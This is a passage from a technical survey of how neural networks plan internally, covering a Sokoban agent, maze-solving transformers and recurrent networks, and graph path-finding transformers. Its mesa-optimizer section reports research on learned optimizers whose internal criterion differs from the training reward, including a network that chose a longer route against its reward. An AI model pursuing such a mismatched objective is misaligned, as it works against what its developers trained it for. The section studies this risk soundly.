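A rule that applies at every square should work on a board of any size. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues ran the network on larger boards by using small probes to read its next action. The probes agreed with the network's original output 77.9% of the time on medium levels. Using the probes, the network solved some levels with three to four times the area of any it had trained on.

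Overall, the network solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than 10×10 in both dimensions and 38 of 203 that were larger in only one. It solved 221 of 486 levels that fit within the original 10×10 size, so the collection was hard for it even at that size. Comparing these rates doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the larger levels may also be harder in other ways.

Zig-zag levels are a cleaner test because they require a very long route but few clever decisions. The agent has to push boxes through a series of long vertical lanes. On boards of 16×16 and above, where extra thinking time did not help, the network pushed boxes through some of the lanes but never found the rest of the path.

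The 2025 study found the reason. Each time a chain grows, its activation gets a little weaker, and on a 40×40 board the plan faded out after 10 to 15 squares. The network had only needed shorter chains in training. If each extension multiplies the activation by a factor *q*, a signal that starts at 1 has strength

*q<sup>k</sup>*

after *k* squares. With a *q* of 0.8, chosen only for illustration, about 1% of the signal is left after 20 squares. More thinking time cannot restore it.

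The researchers multiplied the weights that update and maintain the memory by 1.2. Without retraining, the network then solved zig-zag levels up to 25×25 and a 40×40 version of the dead-end level. In the illustration, a factor of 1.2 would raise *q* to 0.96, leaving 44% of the signal after 20 squares. A factor of 1.4 would raise *q* above 1, so the signal would grow as it spread and become hard for negative signals to overcome. The real network did become unstable at higher factors. The paper is inconsistent about which factor solved the 40×40 level. The main text gives 1.4, but an appendix gives 1.2 and shows the network stuck in a loop at 1.4. The appendix is probably right, since it describes the procedure and shows the failure.

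This repair is good evidence for the algorithm, because a rough understanding of it led to a simple change that fixed a known failure. It also shows that the algorithm is approximate. A hand-written route-finding program would mark each square as reached or not reached, and the mark would not fade with distance, but the network's plan still fades on much larger boards, even with the stronger weights.

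### Does this count as search?

Bush and colleagues describe the algorithm as parallelized bidirectional search, meaning that it works forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and extends many parts of the plan at once. They based this description on pictures of plans decoded with probes, before anyone had found the kernels. Their definition of planning requires the agent to evaluate its plans. As evidence that it does, they show cases in which the agent first plans an obvious but impossible route and then replaces it with a longer one, or changes which box will go to which target. They call this evidence qualitative. A plan can change for many reasons, so the pictures alone cannot show that the network evaluated it.

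In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that this network does not search under their stricter definition, which requires a network to compare several plans by their predicted outcomes. One reason was that they could not find the value of each plan. During training, a part of the network called the critic learns to predict future reward. A probe on a whole layer explained at least 97.7% of the variance in the critic's estimate, but the probe seemed to work by counting the squares that the agent would step on. Probes on single squares were less accurate, and the researchers saw no sign that these probes were reading the values of competing plans.

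Their other test used A\*, a standard search algorithm that keeps a list of positions to explore and expands the most promising one next. If the network worked similarly, it should need more thinking steps on levels where A\* expands more positions. The researchers found little relationship between the two. This is weak evidence against search in general, because A\* expands one position at a time while the network extends chains all over the board at once, so there is no strong reason to expect the two measures to agree. The researchers acknowledged that the network might search with a different heuristic.

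In their 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues break search into four parts and find a counterpart to each in the network. The parts are a way to represent states, a transition model of what can follow from each action, a heuristic that guides exploration, and a value function that picks the final plan. The extension kernels act as the transition model, since they encode where a pushed box will end up. An arrow's strength acts as its value, because negative signals from dead ends weaken the arrow and the network picks the strongest one. The heuristics are the least understood part. Chains tend to grow towards boxes and targets within about 10 to 15 squares, for example, but nobody knows how.

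These findings meet much of the stricter definition. In the example with two routes, the network represents both at the same time and then selects one, which the 2024 study could not show. It is less clear whether the network evaluates their outcomes. The experiment with the wall shows that an arrow's strength carries information about what happens further along the route, but the network has no separate estimate of how the game would turn out. In the slides for a later talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues say they can identify "sort of a value function". The words "search" and "value function" were in the paper's earlier title but are not in its final one.

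The Sokoban network doesn't score complete plans, but that alone doesn't rule out calling it search. Breadth-first search doesn't score them either. It extends all routes one step at a time and stops at the first one that reaches the goal, which is the shortest. The Sokoban network works similarly, except that its signals fade and it is biased toward straight lines.

The network mostly plans for each box separately and has no unified representation of the whole board. A conventional Sokoban solver, by contrast, considers positions of the whole board and works out how each push changes the options for every other box. The 2024 paper describes a level in which the agent keeps trying to put two boxes on the same target, a mistake one would expect from planning for each box separately. The evidence therefore fits a search for routes on a map better than a search through possible futures of the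 game.

### Is the network a mesa-optimizer?

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" for a trained model that is itself an optimizer. They define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside it. They stress that a system's behaviour cannot show whether it is an optimizer. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without doing any searching, because its designer did the optimizing.

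"Risks from Learned Optimization" warns that a model trained to score well on one objective may come to pursue another. In its example, an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red might learn to look for doors or for red things, and nobody could tell which until it met a blue door. A model that searches competently for the wrong thing could do more damage than one that fails.

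FAR AI, the research organization behind the Sokoban studies by Taufeeque and colleagues, called this type of network a mesa-optimizer in a 2024 post, *Pacing outside the box*. The evidence then was largely behavioural, especially the benefit of extra thinking time, so it did not meet the 2019 definition. The 2025 paper has much better grounds for using the term. It presents the network as the first clear example of a mesa-optimizer agent, citing the planning process and learned value function inside it.

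The paper also reports that this internal value differs from the training reward. The step penalty of 0.1 points means that shorter solutions earn more reward, but the path channels do not track length. To show this, the researchers built a level with routes of 7 and 13 squares and wrote both into the network's memory with two squares missing from each. The network completed both and chose the longer route, because that route's final arrows arrived with higher activation. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, the network chose the shorter route.

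The network ordinarily chooses short routes, because chains grow one square at a time and a short route usually connects sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues consider the difference harmless. In their test, the longer route would take six extra pushes and lose 0.6 of the 14 points available for placing four boxes and finishing a level.

This may show a shortcut in the method rather than a different goal, just as a delivery driver who takes the first workable route still wants to arrive quickly. The test also starts from a memory that the researchers wrote by hand, which the network might never reach on its own. But the network had both complete routes available and discarded the better one, and whatever the critic has learned about length did not correct the choice. The safest reading is that the part of the network that selects routes uses a different criterion from the reward. This does not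 imply that the network has a goal of its own in any richer sense.

The sceptic has a better argument on the requirement that the objective be explicitly represented. The network represents where the targets are and starts chains from them. But the aim of getting boxes there seems to be built into the kernels, and the researchers have not identified a separate objective against which the network checks its plans. One could answer that the arrow strengths play this role, but then the same numbers would be both the plan and its score, and the objective would be explicit only in a loose sense.

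Hubinger and colleagues count ordinary planning algorithms as optimizers, so their definition was not meant to require human-like desires. Even so, Hubinger told the podcast AXRP (2021) that optimization is notoriously difficult to define. The post *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, about an earlier FAR AI project, sensibly calls a maze-solving network "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but adds that its narrow range of goals makes it a poor model of more capable systems. The Sokoban network can handle new layouts and extra boxes, but its goal is always to get boxes onto targets.

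In the 2019 paper, Hubinger and colleagues are mainly concerned with systems that consistently push towards an unsafe objective. They assume that internal search is enough to produce such a system, but they note in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient. The Sokoban network gives some reason for this doubt, since it does something close to search but chooses between routes according to which chain of arrows arrives most strongly.

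## Do maze-solving networks search, or do they only hold a map?

Transformers that read a maze as text build an internal map of it, and editing the map changes the route they write. Nobody has yet worked out how these transformers get from the map to the route. Route-finding is easier to observe in recurrent networks that see the maze as a picture. The best-studied one fills in dead ends until only the route is left, but this method fails when the maze contains a loop.

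### A maze written as text

In the post *Understanding mesa optimization using toy models*, Michael Ivanitskiy, Alex Spies and their team set out to find a small transformer that searches. They chose mazes because people already understand the algorithms that solve them.

Every cell of the grid has its own token, such as (1,2). The input first lists the maze's connections in random order, using four tokens for each: a cell, a connecting arrow, a neighbouring cell and a semicolon. Walls are represented only by missing connections. The input then gives the start and the target, and ends with a marker that opens the path. The transformer must write the shortest route, one cell at a time, followed by a marker that closes it. Nothing prevents it from crossing a wall or jumping to a cell on the far side of the grid.

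Most of the mazes have no loops, so exactly one route connects any two cells. A model that takes a wrong turn at a fork in one of these mazes can reach the goal only by going back.

### Reading the map

Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, studied a model with 1.2 million parameters trained only on mazes without forks and a model with 9.6 million parameters trained on mazes with forks.

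Each linear probe used the activations at a single token, the marker that opens the path, to predict whether there was a wall on one side of one cell. In the larger model, the probes together could reconstruct almost the entire maze, and they were most accurate at the second of its 12 layers. The average accuracies slightly overstate how much the probes decoded, because the outer walls are always there and a probe can predict them without using the activations.

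The map is only loosely linked to the model's skill at solving mazes. The smaller model had no clear map, and probes found none in some other models that solved mazes well, although they did find one in the very best models. In the larger model, the map became readable during the same periods of training when maze-solving improved most. Ivanitskiy and colleagues call this "suggestive but incomplete evidence" that the map plays a causal role.

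On unseen 6×6 mazes with forks, the larger model's route ended at the target 99.2% of the time, but only 84.0% of its routes obeyed the walls. It got the first step away from the start right in 86.7% of mazes, compared with 99.2% for a random step before the target. Many later steps just continue along a corridor, while the first often depends on what lies much further on, so the model did worst at the step where it most needed to look ahead.

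The authors also examined attention heads, the parts of a transformer that copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. One head in the smaller model mostly attends to cells one open step away from the current cell. That could explain how the model follows a corridor, but not how it chooses at a fork.

### Editing the map

*Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the map affects how a network solves mazes. It studied two six-layer transformers, Stan and Terry, with about 19 million parameters each. Stan solved 96.6% of mazes and Terry 94.3%. They differ mainly in how they track a token's position in the input. Stan learned a separate code for every position, while Terry uses a scheme called rotary embedding.

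Both models start building the map in the first layer. At each semicolon, three of Stan's eight heads and all four of Terry's attend to the tokens one or three positions back, which are the two cells of the latest connection. After one layer, each semicolon holds a record of one connection. Stan's three heads split the cells by colour, as if the maze were a chessboard. One head attends mainly to cells of one colour, and the other two attend mainly to cells of the opposite colour. Neighbouring cells always have opposite colours, so the three heads together can capture both ends of every connection.

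The researchers then looked for the same records with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns its own large set of features and rewrites activations as combinations of a few of them. In Terry, a single feature represents each connection. Stan uses two, a general one for semicolons and a specific one for the connection. Spies and colleagues suggest that this split is why earlier attempts to edit such maps with linear probes failed, since a probe's direction would also disturb the general feature. The features matched well with what Stan's heads write, and in both models interfering with the heads changed the features.

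The experimenters added a connection by raising its feature at every semicolon to the highest value they had observed, and removed one by setting its feature to zero. They tested each connection on 200 mazes and counted a success when the model wrote the correct route for the altered maze.

Adding connections worked better than removing them. In Stan, 35% of additions succeeded and every removal failed. But Stan's removals weren't a fair test, because they start from a maze with more connections than the mazes Stan was trained on, and Stan fails on such mazes even without edits. The evidence for an asymmetry therefore comes mainly from Terry. Spies and colleagues suggest that the models rely more on signs that a connection is present than on signs that it is absent. Alternatively, later layers may still read the "removed" connection from the original cell tokens, which the edit leaves in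 place.

Stan could use an extra connection that the experimenters wrote into its activations, which is surprising because it would have failed if the same connection had appeared in its input. The part of Stan that finds routes seems to generalize further than the part that reads the maze.

### From the map to the route

These experiments establish that the transformers have a world model and use it, but not that they search. A network would respond to an edited map whether it compared several routes or traced a single route back from the target. Spies and colleagues edited the activations after the first layer and recorded the resulting route, but they did not analyse what the other five layers did in between. They mention features related to the path only because these made the connection features harder to isolate.

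The 2023 post had proposed a more direct test: training a probe for each cell to predict whether the cell lies on the future path. Neither paper reports such a probe. A probe that worked would be evidence of a plan, and researchers could use it to check whether several candidate paths appeared before only one remained.

There is still a good argument that these models look ahead. As the post points out, a model that reliably takes the right fork in a loop-free maze must somehow take into account what lies beyond that fork. With only six layers, it also can't follow a long route at one cell per layer, so it would have to process several cells at once. Researchers have found computations of this kind in transformers that find paths through abstract graphs, but not yet in Stan or Terry.

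### Running longer on bigger mazes

With recurrent networks, researchers can watch the route emerge. Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, proposed that such a network could learn on easy problems and then solve harder ones by running for longer. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, took this much further. Their network receives a picture of the maze, *d*, and applies the same block of layers *T* repeatedly to its internal state *u*:

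*u<sub>j</sub>* = *T*(*u<sub>j−1</sub>*, *d*) for *j* = 1, 2, …, *K*.

A final set of layers turns *u<sub>K</sub>* into a picture of the route. The network trained only on 9×9 mazes with at most 30 iterations. These sizes count walls as squares, so a 9×9 maze has 5×5 cells. With more iterations, it solved about 97% of 59×59 mazes and 74 of 100 mazes at 201×201. In 20 of the 26 failures, a single pixel was wrong.

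This was possible because the network was designed to receive the maze as input again at every iteration, and its training often started from a half-finished solution, so it learned to make progress from any point. When the experimenters erased its state after it had solved a maze, or replaced that state with one from a different maze, it reached the right answer again. The network does more than store a picture of the maze, since it keeps correcting its route to fit the maze it is given.

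*Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (2026) measured when each pixel of the answer last changes in this network. The average was iteration 6.2 for 9×9 mazes and 19.7 for 33×33 mazes, so bigger mazes take longer to work out. The network could not solve any maze when each pixel's state was frozen once its answer had settled. This suggests that a pixel's later updates still help the network work out neighbouring pixels, though the test covered one network and 32 mazes of each size.

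The post *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes the algorithm that a network of this design likely uses, based on watching one solve a 33×33 maze. The algorithm first marks squares with walls on three sides as dead ends, except for the start and target. The mark then spreads back along the corridor and stops at a junction until all but one of the branches have been settled. If those branches are all dead ends, the algorithm fills the junction too and the mark continues, but if one of them leads to the start or target, the junction stays open. At the end, only the route between the start and target is left open.

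This procedure produces a complete plan without search in the strict sense, because it never generates alternative routes or scores them. It doesn't need to in a maze without loops, where there is only one route to find.

### What happens when there are loops

In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) object that size is only one kind of difficulty. They confirmed that Bansal and colleagues' network handles larger mazes. Given 3,000 iterations, it solved every test maze up to 99×99. They then changed two things other than size.

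When Knutson and colleagues opened some walls to create loops, accuracy fell steeply, and running the network beyond 30 iterations did not help. Dead-end filling fails in the same way. Every square on a loop has at least two open neighbours, so none is a dead end, and the whole loop stays in the answer. They wrote a dead-end-filling program and compared it with the network on 143,000 mazes of various sizes and with different numbers of loops. The two produced identical outputs on 98.8% of the mazes, including ones they got wrong.

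The other change was to the number of open neighbours around the start, which was always one in training. When the start could have several, accuracy on 9×9 mazes dropped from 100% to 72%. A dead-end-filling program would still solve these mazes, so the network has learned something narrower than the algorithm it resembles. A second network, trained with a different method, dropped only to 94%, but it had matched dead-end filling less closely.

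Retraining on mazes with loops only partly solves the problem. Giving each wall in the training mazes even a 1% chance of being opened greatly improved accuracy across the varied test set. But as the training mazes gained more loops, the networks became worse at larger mazes, and Knutson and colleagues could no longer identify an algorithm behind their answers. This weakens the hope that more varied training will turn a shortcut into a general method.

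The networks seem to lack a measure of distance, which a solver needs to choose the shorter side of a loop. *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models* (2026) describes a small model of another type that also learned to fill dead ends but had nowhere to store distances. It solved none of 1,000 test mazes with loops. An extended version, with a hidden layer and 11 more learned parameters, solved 99.9%.

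### Newer maze solvers

In *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata*, Etcheverry, Miotti and colleagues (2026) trained a network in which each square receives information only from its immediate neighbours. The network has about 10,000 parameters, compared with 784,000 for that of Bansal and colleagues. Both were trained on 9×9 mazes. The smaller network solved all the 201×201 test mazes. Activation spreads along many corridors at once, and then waves travel back from the dead ends and erase it.

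A somewhat larger version, trained on shortest routes, solved 94.7% of 30×30 mazes with loops. In one example, it first produced a valid route that was too long, then a shorter one, and finally the shortest. This looks more like search than dead-end filling does. But the evidence comes from the network's output, and a network can keep improving one route without comparing two.

Networks in which distant squares can exchange information directly behave differently. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) studied a 27-million-parameter recurrent transformer on the same kind of 30×30 maze and found that most of the route appeared after the first update, with no visible wave. *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning* (Miyanishi and Morimura, 2026) likewise found that the internal state changes most at the first step.

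Rodrigues and Kang's probes could also tell from the state, with over 92% accuracy, whether the model's route connected the start to the target. Removing the directions the probes had found did no more damage than removing random ones. But replacing one of the model's two internal states with the corresponding state from another maze ruined 43% to 56% of valid routes from the fourth step onward. The state as a whole therefore carries the route, but the probes had not found the part of it that the model depends on.

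A network may work out a route step by step even if the whole route appears in its output at once. *TACIT* (2026) reports that, in a transformer that draws solutions to maze pictures, the start, middle and end of the route appeared at the same moment in all 20 mazes tested. It concludes that the model finds the route as a whole rather than constructing it step by step. But the test tracked only the drawing, so it doesn't rule out that the network's eight blocks of layers worked out the route in stages before any of it appeared.

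Some frontier models solve mazes by writing out their reasoning. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 solved 96% of a set of maze pictures and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 79%. The models converted each picture into a text grid and then worked through possible paths in their chain of thought, often using thousands of tokens. They gave up when a path was too long to work through within the token limit. This is much closer to search than anything shown inside Stan or Terry, but it happens in writing, so it is not evidence of latent planning.

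## How do transformers trained on graphs find a path in one forward pass?

Researchers have found two main methods inside small transformers. One works backward from the goal to the start, one edge per layer. The other works out which nodes each node can reach, for all nodes in parallel, and can double the distance it covers with every layer. Transformers trained on unsuitable graphs, or given too much of the answer during training, learn shortcuts instead.

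### The task and the star graph

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that connect them. In most of these experiments, each edge can be followed in only one direction. The transformer reads the edges in random order, along with a start and a goal, and outputs the next node on a path between them. The experimenters assign node names at random for every graph, so only the edges carry information. A maze is also a graph, but the name of a maze cell gives its position on the grid.

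The star graph is about the simplest case that requires planning. This one has node 7 at its centre and three arms:

- 7 → 2 → 9 → 4
- 7 → 5 → 1 → 8
- 7 → 3 → 6 → 0

The transformer receives the graph only as a shuffled list of edges (6→0, 7→5, 2→9 and so on). If the start is 7 and the goal is 8, the correct first step is to 5. The edge 7→5 alone doesn't show that 5 is a better choice than 2 or 3, because the goal is two edges beyond 5. The path doesn't branch after 5.

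The look-ahead distance measures how far ahead the transformer has to look to make that choice. Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, define it as the number of rounds of breadth-first search needed to settle the next node. In the star above it is three. In a single chain of nodes it is one, however long the chain, because the start has only one neighbour. Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, write it as

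*L* = min(|*P*|, max<sub>i</sub> |*S<sub>i</sub>*|),

where |*P*| is the length of the path to the goal and the |*S<sub>i</sub>*| are the lengths of the other paths from the start. The minimum is there because a search can also succeed by elimination. If the two wrong arms were only two edges long, the look-ahead would be two.

The star is much easier to solve backwards, because starting from the goal there is only one edge to follow at each step. The only edge into 8 comes from 1, and the only edge into 1 comes from 5.

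### Climbing back from the goal

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, found a transformer that works this way. It has six layers, each with one attention head, and 1.2 million parameters. They trained it on 150,000 random 16-node trees whose nodes have at most two children. Given the root and a leaf, it had to write the whole path between them, one node per forward pass. It got the complete path right for 99.7% of 15,000 unseen trees.

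Each edge is two tokens, the node it leaves and the node it enters. The first layer's attention head copies the first node into the activations at the second token. A linear probe could then decode the whole edge from that one position with an F1 of 1.00, compared with 0.11 before the layer. The first layer also copies the goal to the last position in the input, where the transformer makes its prediction.

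In the following layers, the heads find the edge that enters the current node and copy the node that the edge leaves. Brinkmann and colleagues call them deduction heads. On the star above, this procedure would begin with 8 at the last position. The second layer would find the edge 1→8 and add 1, the third would add 5, and the fourth would add 7. Since 7 is the start, the next node must be 5. A six-layer transformer can climb five edges because it uses the first layer to assemble the edges.

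To test this account, the researchers used causal scrubbing, a stricter method related to activation patching. If the third layer only records the node two edges above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees with the same node there. The researchers swapped the outputs of heads between trees that shared this node but otherwise differed. For paths of up to five edges, the transformer kept close to 100% of its performance, so very little else in those outputs can matter.

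To find longer paths, the transformer also climbs from several other nodes in parallel and stores the resulting pieces of path at positions it doesn't otherwise use, such as the commas. If the last position holds a path from B to the goal and a comma holds one from A to B, a later layer can join them. A probe recovered these pieces with an F1 of 0.93. When the researchers overwrote them with pieces from another tree, predictions hardly changed for paths of up to five edges but changed a lot for longer ones.

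The transformer also uses a cruder rule, which helps when it hasn't connected a next step to the goal. In the last two layers, attention heads use each edge to lower the score of the node it enters and raise the score of the node it leaves. For a node in the middle of the tree, the two effects roughly cancel. A leaf has no outgoing edges, so its score falls. The heads skip the edges that leave the current node, so its children's scores aren't lowered, and those with children of their own have their scores raised. The transformer therefore favours a next step that isn't a dead end.

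The transformer has a plan, because it represents a route before writing it and that route determines what it writes. But it doesn't search in the strict sense, because each node in a tree has only one path upwards and the transformer never has to compare alternatives. The detailed analysis covers only inputs that list the edges from the leaves upwards, though the researchers saw similar mechanisms with other orders. They also gave each node two tokens, one for edges leaving it and one for edges entering it, which probably makes edges easier to match.

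### Joining sets of reachable nodes

Climbing is slow because each layer adds only one edge. If nine nodes form a chain, 0 → 1 → 2 and so on up to 8, going from one end to the other takes eight layers. Now suppose that each node has a set of the nodes reachable from it, which at first contains only its immediate neighbour, and that each layer adds to this set the set belonging to the furthest node reached so far.

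| Rounds of joining | Furthest node reached from 0 | Furthest node reached from 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 |

In the third round, node 0 can already reach 4, and 4 can already reach 8, so one step joins the two halves. Each round doubles the distance covered, so this path takes three rounds instead of eight. In general, a distance of *d* edges takes *d* rounds by climbing but about log<sub>2</sub> *d* by joining, so joining would cover a path of 1,024 edges in ten rounds.

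Saparov and colleagues found that small transformers use an algorithm they call path merging. The activations at each node's token hold a set of nodes reachable from it, or a set of nodes that can reach it. An attention head finds a node at the edge of this set and adds that node's own set to it. This happens for all nodes at once, including those on the wrong branches. At the end, the transformer can pick the neighbour of the start node that leads to the goal.

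In the Sokoban network, information mostly spreads one square per layer, so the board restricts how it moves. The graph doesn't restrict a transformer in this way, because each token can attend to any other that the model's design allows it to see. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) makes the same contrast with graph neural networks, which pass messages only along edges. To decide whether a graph is connected, those networks need a depth that grows as a power of the graph's size, while a depth that grows with the logarithm of its size is enough for a transformer.

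### How the researchers extracted the algorithm

Saparov and colleagues reconstructed the computation separately for each input and then checked what kind of algorithm it was, rather than looking for path merging from the start. Their transformer had six layers, a hidden dimension of 16 and one attention head per layer, small enough to test every attention weight (how strongly one token draws on another).

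They ran the transformer normally, then set each attention weight in the last layer, one at a time, to zero or to a large value. If this noticeably lowered the score of the original answer, they marked the weight as important. They repeated this for the earlier layers, where a weight also counted as important if it affected an important weight in the last layer.

Next, to find what information each important weight depended on, they replaced a node's name with an unused one, or blanked out a position in the input, and checked whether the match between the two tokens changed. They then worked forwards from the input, recording what information each token could have received by each layer. They kept a step only if the information it needed was already available and the step led to the final answer.

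They did this for 2,000 inputs, 100 for each look-ahead distance. They counted an input as explained if each node on the correct path had an unbroken chain of merges carrying it from its own token to the last token. Path merging explained almost all inputs in the successfully trained transformers and almost none in an untrained one, so the method doesn't detect merging in every transformer.

This is good evidence that the merges happen and that the answer depends on them, but weaker evidence that they are the whole algorithm. The researchers discarded steps that were neither merges nor copies from nodes reachable from the start or goal, and they acknowledge that other rules may also operate. Brinkmann and colleagues used a harder test, measuring how much performance remains when only the supposed algorithm is left intact, but no comparable figure exists for path merging.

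Path merging is closer to search than climbing from the goal is, because the transformer processes all the branches and selects one by its outcome, though it only checks whether each branch can reach the goal. A set of reachable nodes also needn't record their order, so the transformer could choose the right next node without representing the route as a sequence. One could equally describe the process as working out which nodes can be reached from which others, at any distance.

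### What the training graphs have to contain

Saparov and colleagues trained the same transformer on three kinds of graph, with up to 41 nodes and 883 million examples each.

- The naïve graphs were random. Each node usually had a single incoming edge and never more than four. The look-ahead was typically one or two, and the chance of a larger one fell exponentially. Above six it was almost never seen.
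- The star graphs had varying numbers of arms and varying arm lengths.
- The balanced graphs contained every look-ahead from 1 to 20 equally often. The generator laid out a path to the goal and rival branches at least as long, then added an incoming path to the start and extra nodes with extra edges. Without those additions, the start would have been the only node with no incoming edge, and a transformer could have used such regularities in place of a search.

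The transformer trained on naïve graphs did poorly when it had to look five steps ahead, even though its training had included some cases like this. The one trained on star graphs did reasonably well on balanced graphs but less well on naïve ones. The one trained on balanced graphs was nearly perfect on all three kinds of graph.

Even with balanced training, a transformer trained on look-aheads up to 12 could handle 13 and 14 but nothing longer. Many of its merges did not join the largest sets available at that layer. If its reach had doubled at each of the five layers after the one that read the edges, it would have covered 32 edges, well over the 20 that could fit in the input. Saparov and colleagues point out that it didn't need to learn this doubling, since it had more layers than its training examples required. The transformer seems to have learned a version of the algorithm that reaches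 slightly further than its training examples required, much like the Sokoban network whose plans faded on large boards.

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, explain mathematically why the choice of graphs matters so much. Their transformers receive a table of two-way edges and say which pairs of nodes are connected. In the simplified design they analyse, each layer can triple the distance covered. If every node has a record of everything within *r* steps, two nodes can match when their records overlap, which bridges up to 2*r* steps, and copying the other node's record adds another *r*. With *L* layers, the maximum distance is therefore

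3<sup>*L*</sup>,

or nine steps for two layers. They prove that with non-negative weights no such transformer can be right on every graph beyond that limit.

During training, this algorithm competes with a shortcut that predicts that two nodes with many neighbours are connected, regardless of the paths between them. When a graph contains connected nodes more than 3<sup>*L*</sup> steps apart, the algorithm can't connect them, so training can reduce the error only by strengthening the shortcut. Ye and colleagues found that ordinary two-layer transformers were almost perfect on random graphs like those they had trained on but almost always failed on two separate chains of ten nodes, even though no distance in those chains exceeds nine. When the researchers removed graphs with distances above nine from the training data, the transformers could solve the chains.

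Removing too many training graphs also hurt, because transformers that saw only short distances did not learn to cover longer ones, even within their limit. The best training set therefore included distances right up to the limit and none beyond it. Saparov and colleagues' results are consistent with the finding about short distances, though their task and networks differ.

Other small transformers find paths without climbing or merging. In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to find shortest paths in graphs of up to ten nodes. The models learned something closer to a set of coordinates for the edges, based on the overall shape of the graph. From this they derived an algorithm that builds a path by using the coordinates to choose each next node greedily. A different method can evidently emerge when the graphs are small and the edges run both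 ways.

### Why larger graphs are harder

Saparov and colleagues then fixed the transformer at eight layers and increased the size of the graphs. For each size, they trained the model from 14 random starting points, using balanced graphs and 236 million examples. A run counted as successful if it reached 99.5% accuracy on the training graphs. As the graphs grew, the proportion of successful runs fell to almost zero.

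Adding parameters did not solve the problem. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, larger transformers got stuck at the same mediocre performance sooner, but they showed no clear tendency to get past it with less training. The same was true of a design closer to current language models, in which each token can attend only to earlier ones. Larger graphs were also harder when the researchers wrote the edges as sentences, such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus". They infer that scaling up transformers will not by itself produce robust search, but that forecast goes well beyond the small networks they trained.

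The trouble seems to lie in learning the algorithm, because deep enough transformers can certainly run it. Merrill and Sabharwal prove in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) that a transformer can decide whether one node is reachable from another if its depth grows with the logarithm of the input length *n*. Their construction needs

18 + 2⌈log<sub>2</sub> *n*⌉

layers, so 38 layers are enough for inputs of length 1,024, and each doubling of the length costs two more. Under widely held assumptions in complexity theory, no fixed number of layers suffices for every length. But a proof that suitable weights exist gives no assurance that training will find them.

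### Why seeing the correct path can prevent planning

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, introduced the star graph to show how ordinary language-model training can fail on a task that needs planning. In that training, known as teacher forcing, the model always sees the correct preceding tokens. If *p* is the problem and *r*<sub>1</sub>, *r*<sub>2</sub>, … are the tokens of the correct answer, training raises the sum

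Σ<sub>i</sub> log *P*(*r<sub>i</sub>* | *p*, *r*<sub>1</sub>, …, *r<sub>i−1</sub>*).

In the star above, the answer is 7, 5, 1, 8. When the model predicts 1, its input already contains 5, so it only has to find the edge that starts with 5 and copy the other end. It can find 8 from 1 the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its trainer.

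Only the prediction of 5 requires planning. This token appears in every training example, but it is hard to learn from because predicting it takes a series of correct steps back from the goal. A model that has learned all but one of those steps does no better than a model that has learned none. If there were ten candidate operations for each of five steps, training would have to find one combination out of 100,000 with no partial improvement to guide it. The later nodes on the path could have taught the steps separately, but the model has already learned to predict them by copying.

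Bachmann and Nagarajan confirmed the failure by training a small transformer from scratch, a pretrained GPT-2 and another type of network, Mamba, on up to 200,000 stars. All three fitted the training examples perfectly. On new stars of the same shape with *d* arms, they found the right path about 1/*d* of the time, as if choosing an arm at random. To check that the models were relying on the cheat, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave them a random first node, which was often on the wrong arm. The models followed whichever arm it was on to the end almost every time.

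Two changes to the training helped. When the models had to write the path in reverse, starting at the goal, even those trained from scratch learned the task. The second change replaced the correct path in the input with identical dummy tokens, so the model had to work out every node from the graph alone. This was usually too hard for the models to learn, but they succeeded on some of the easier stars, learning the nodes nearest the goal first. The transformers could therefore represent the solution, but the usual training did not lead them to it.

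How far does this failure extend? Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that it could affect story-writing, where an author has to settle a later event before writing an earlier one, but they did not test this. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, argues that the star is an unusually fragile case. Frydenlund reproduced the failure on stars with only nine nodes, then found several small changes that made small stars learnable with teacher forcing still in place:

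- hiding or replacing some of the nodes in the correct path
- training on arms with side branches
- naming a random node on the arm as the target
- mixing arms of different lengths.

The last two still let the model predict most nodes by copying, so the cheat can't be the whole explanation. Frydenlund proposes that success depends on whether training includes easier versions of the problem. A model that learns to trace the path back from a target one edge away can build on that to handle two edges, and so on. The original star graphs all have the same arm length, so training on them doesn't include these easier versions.

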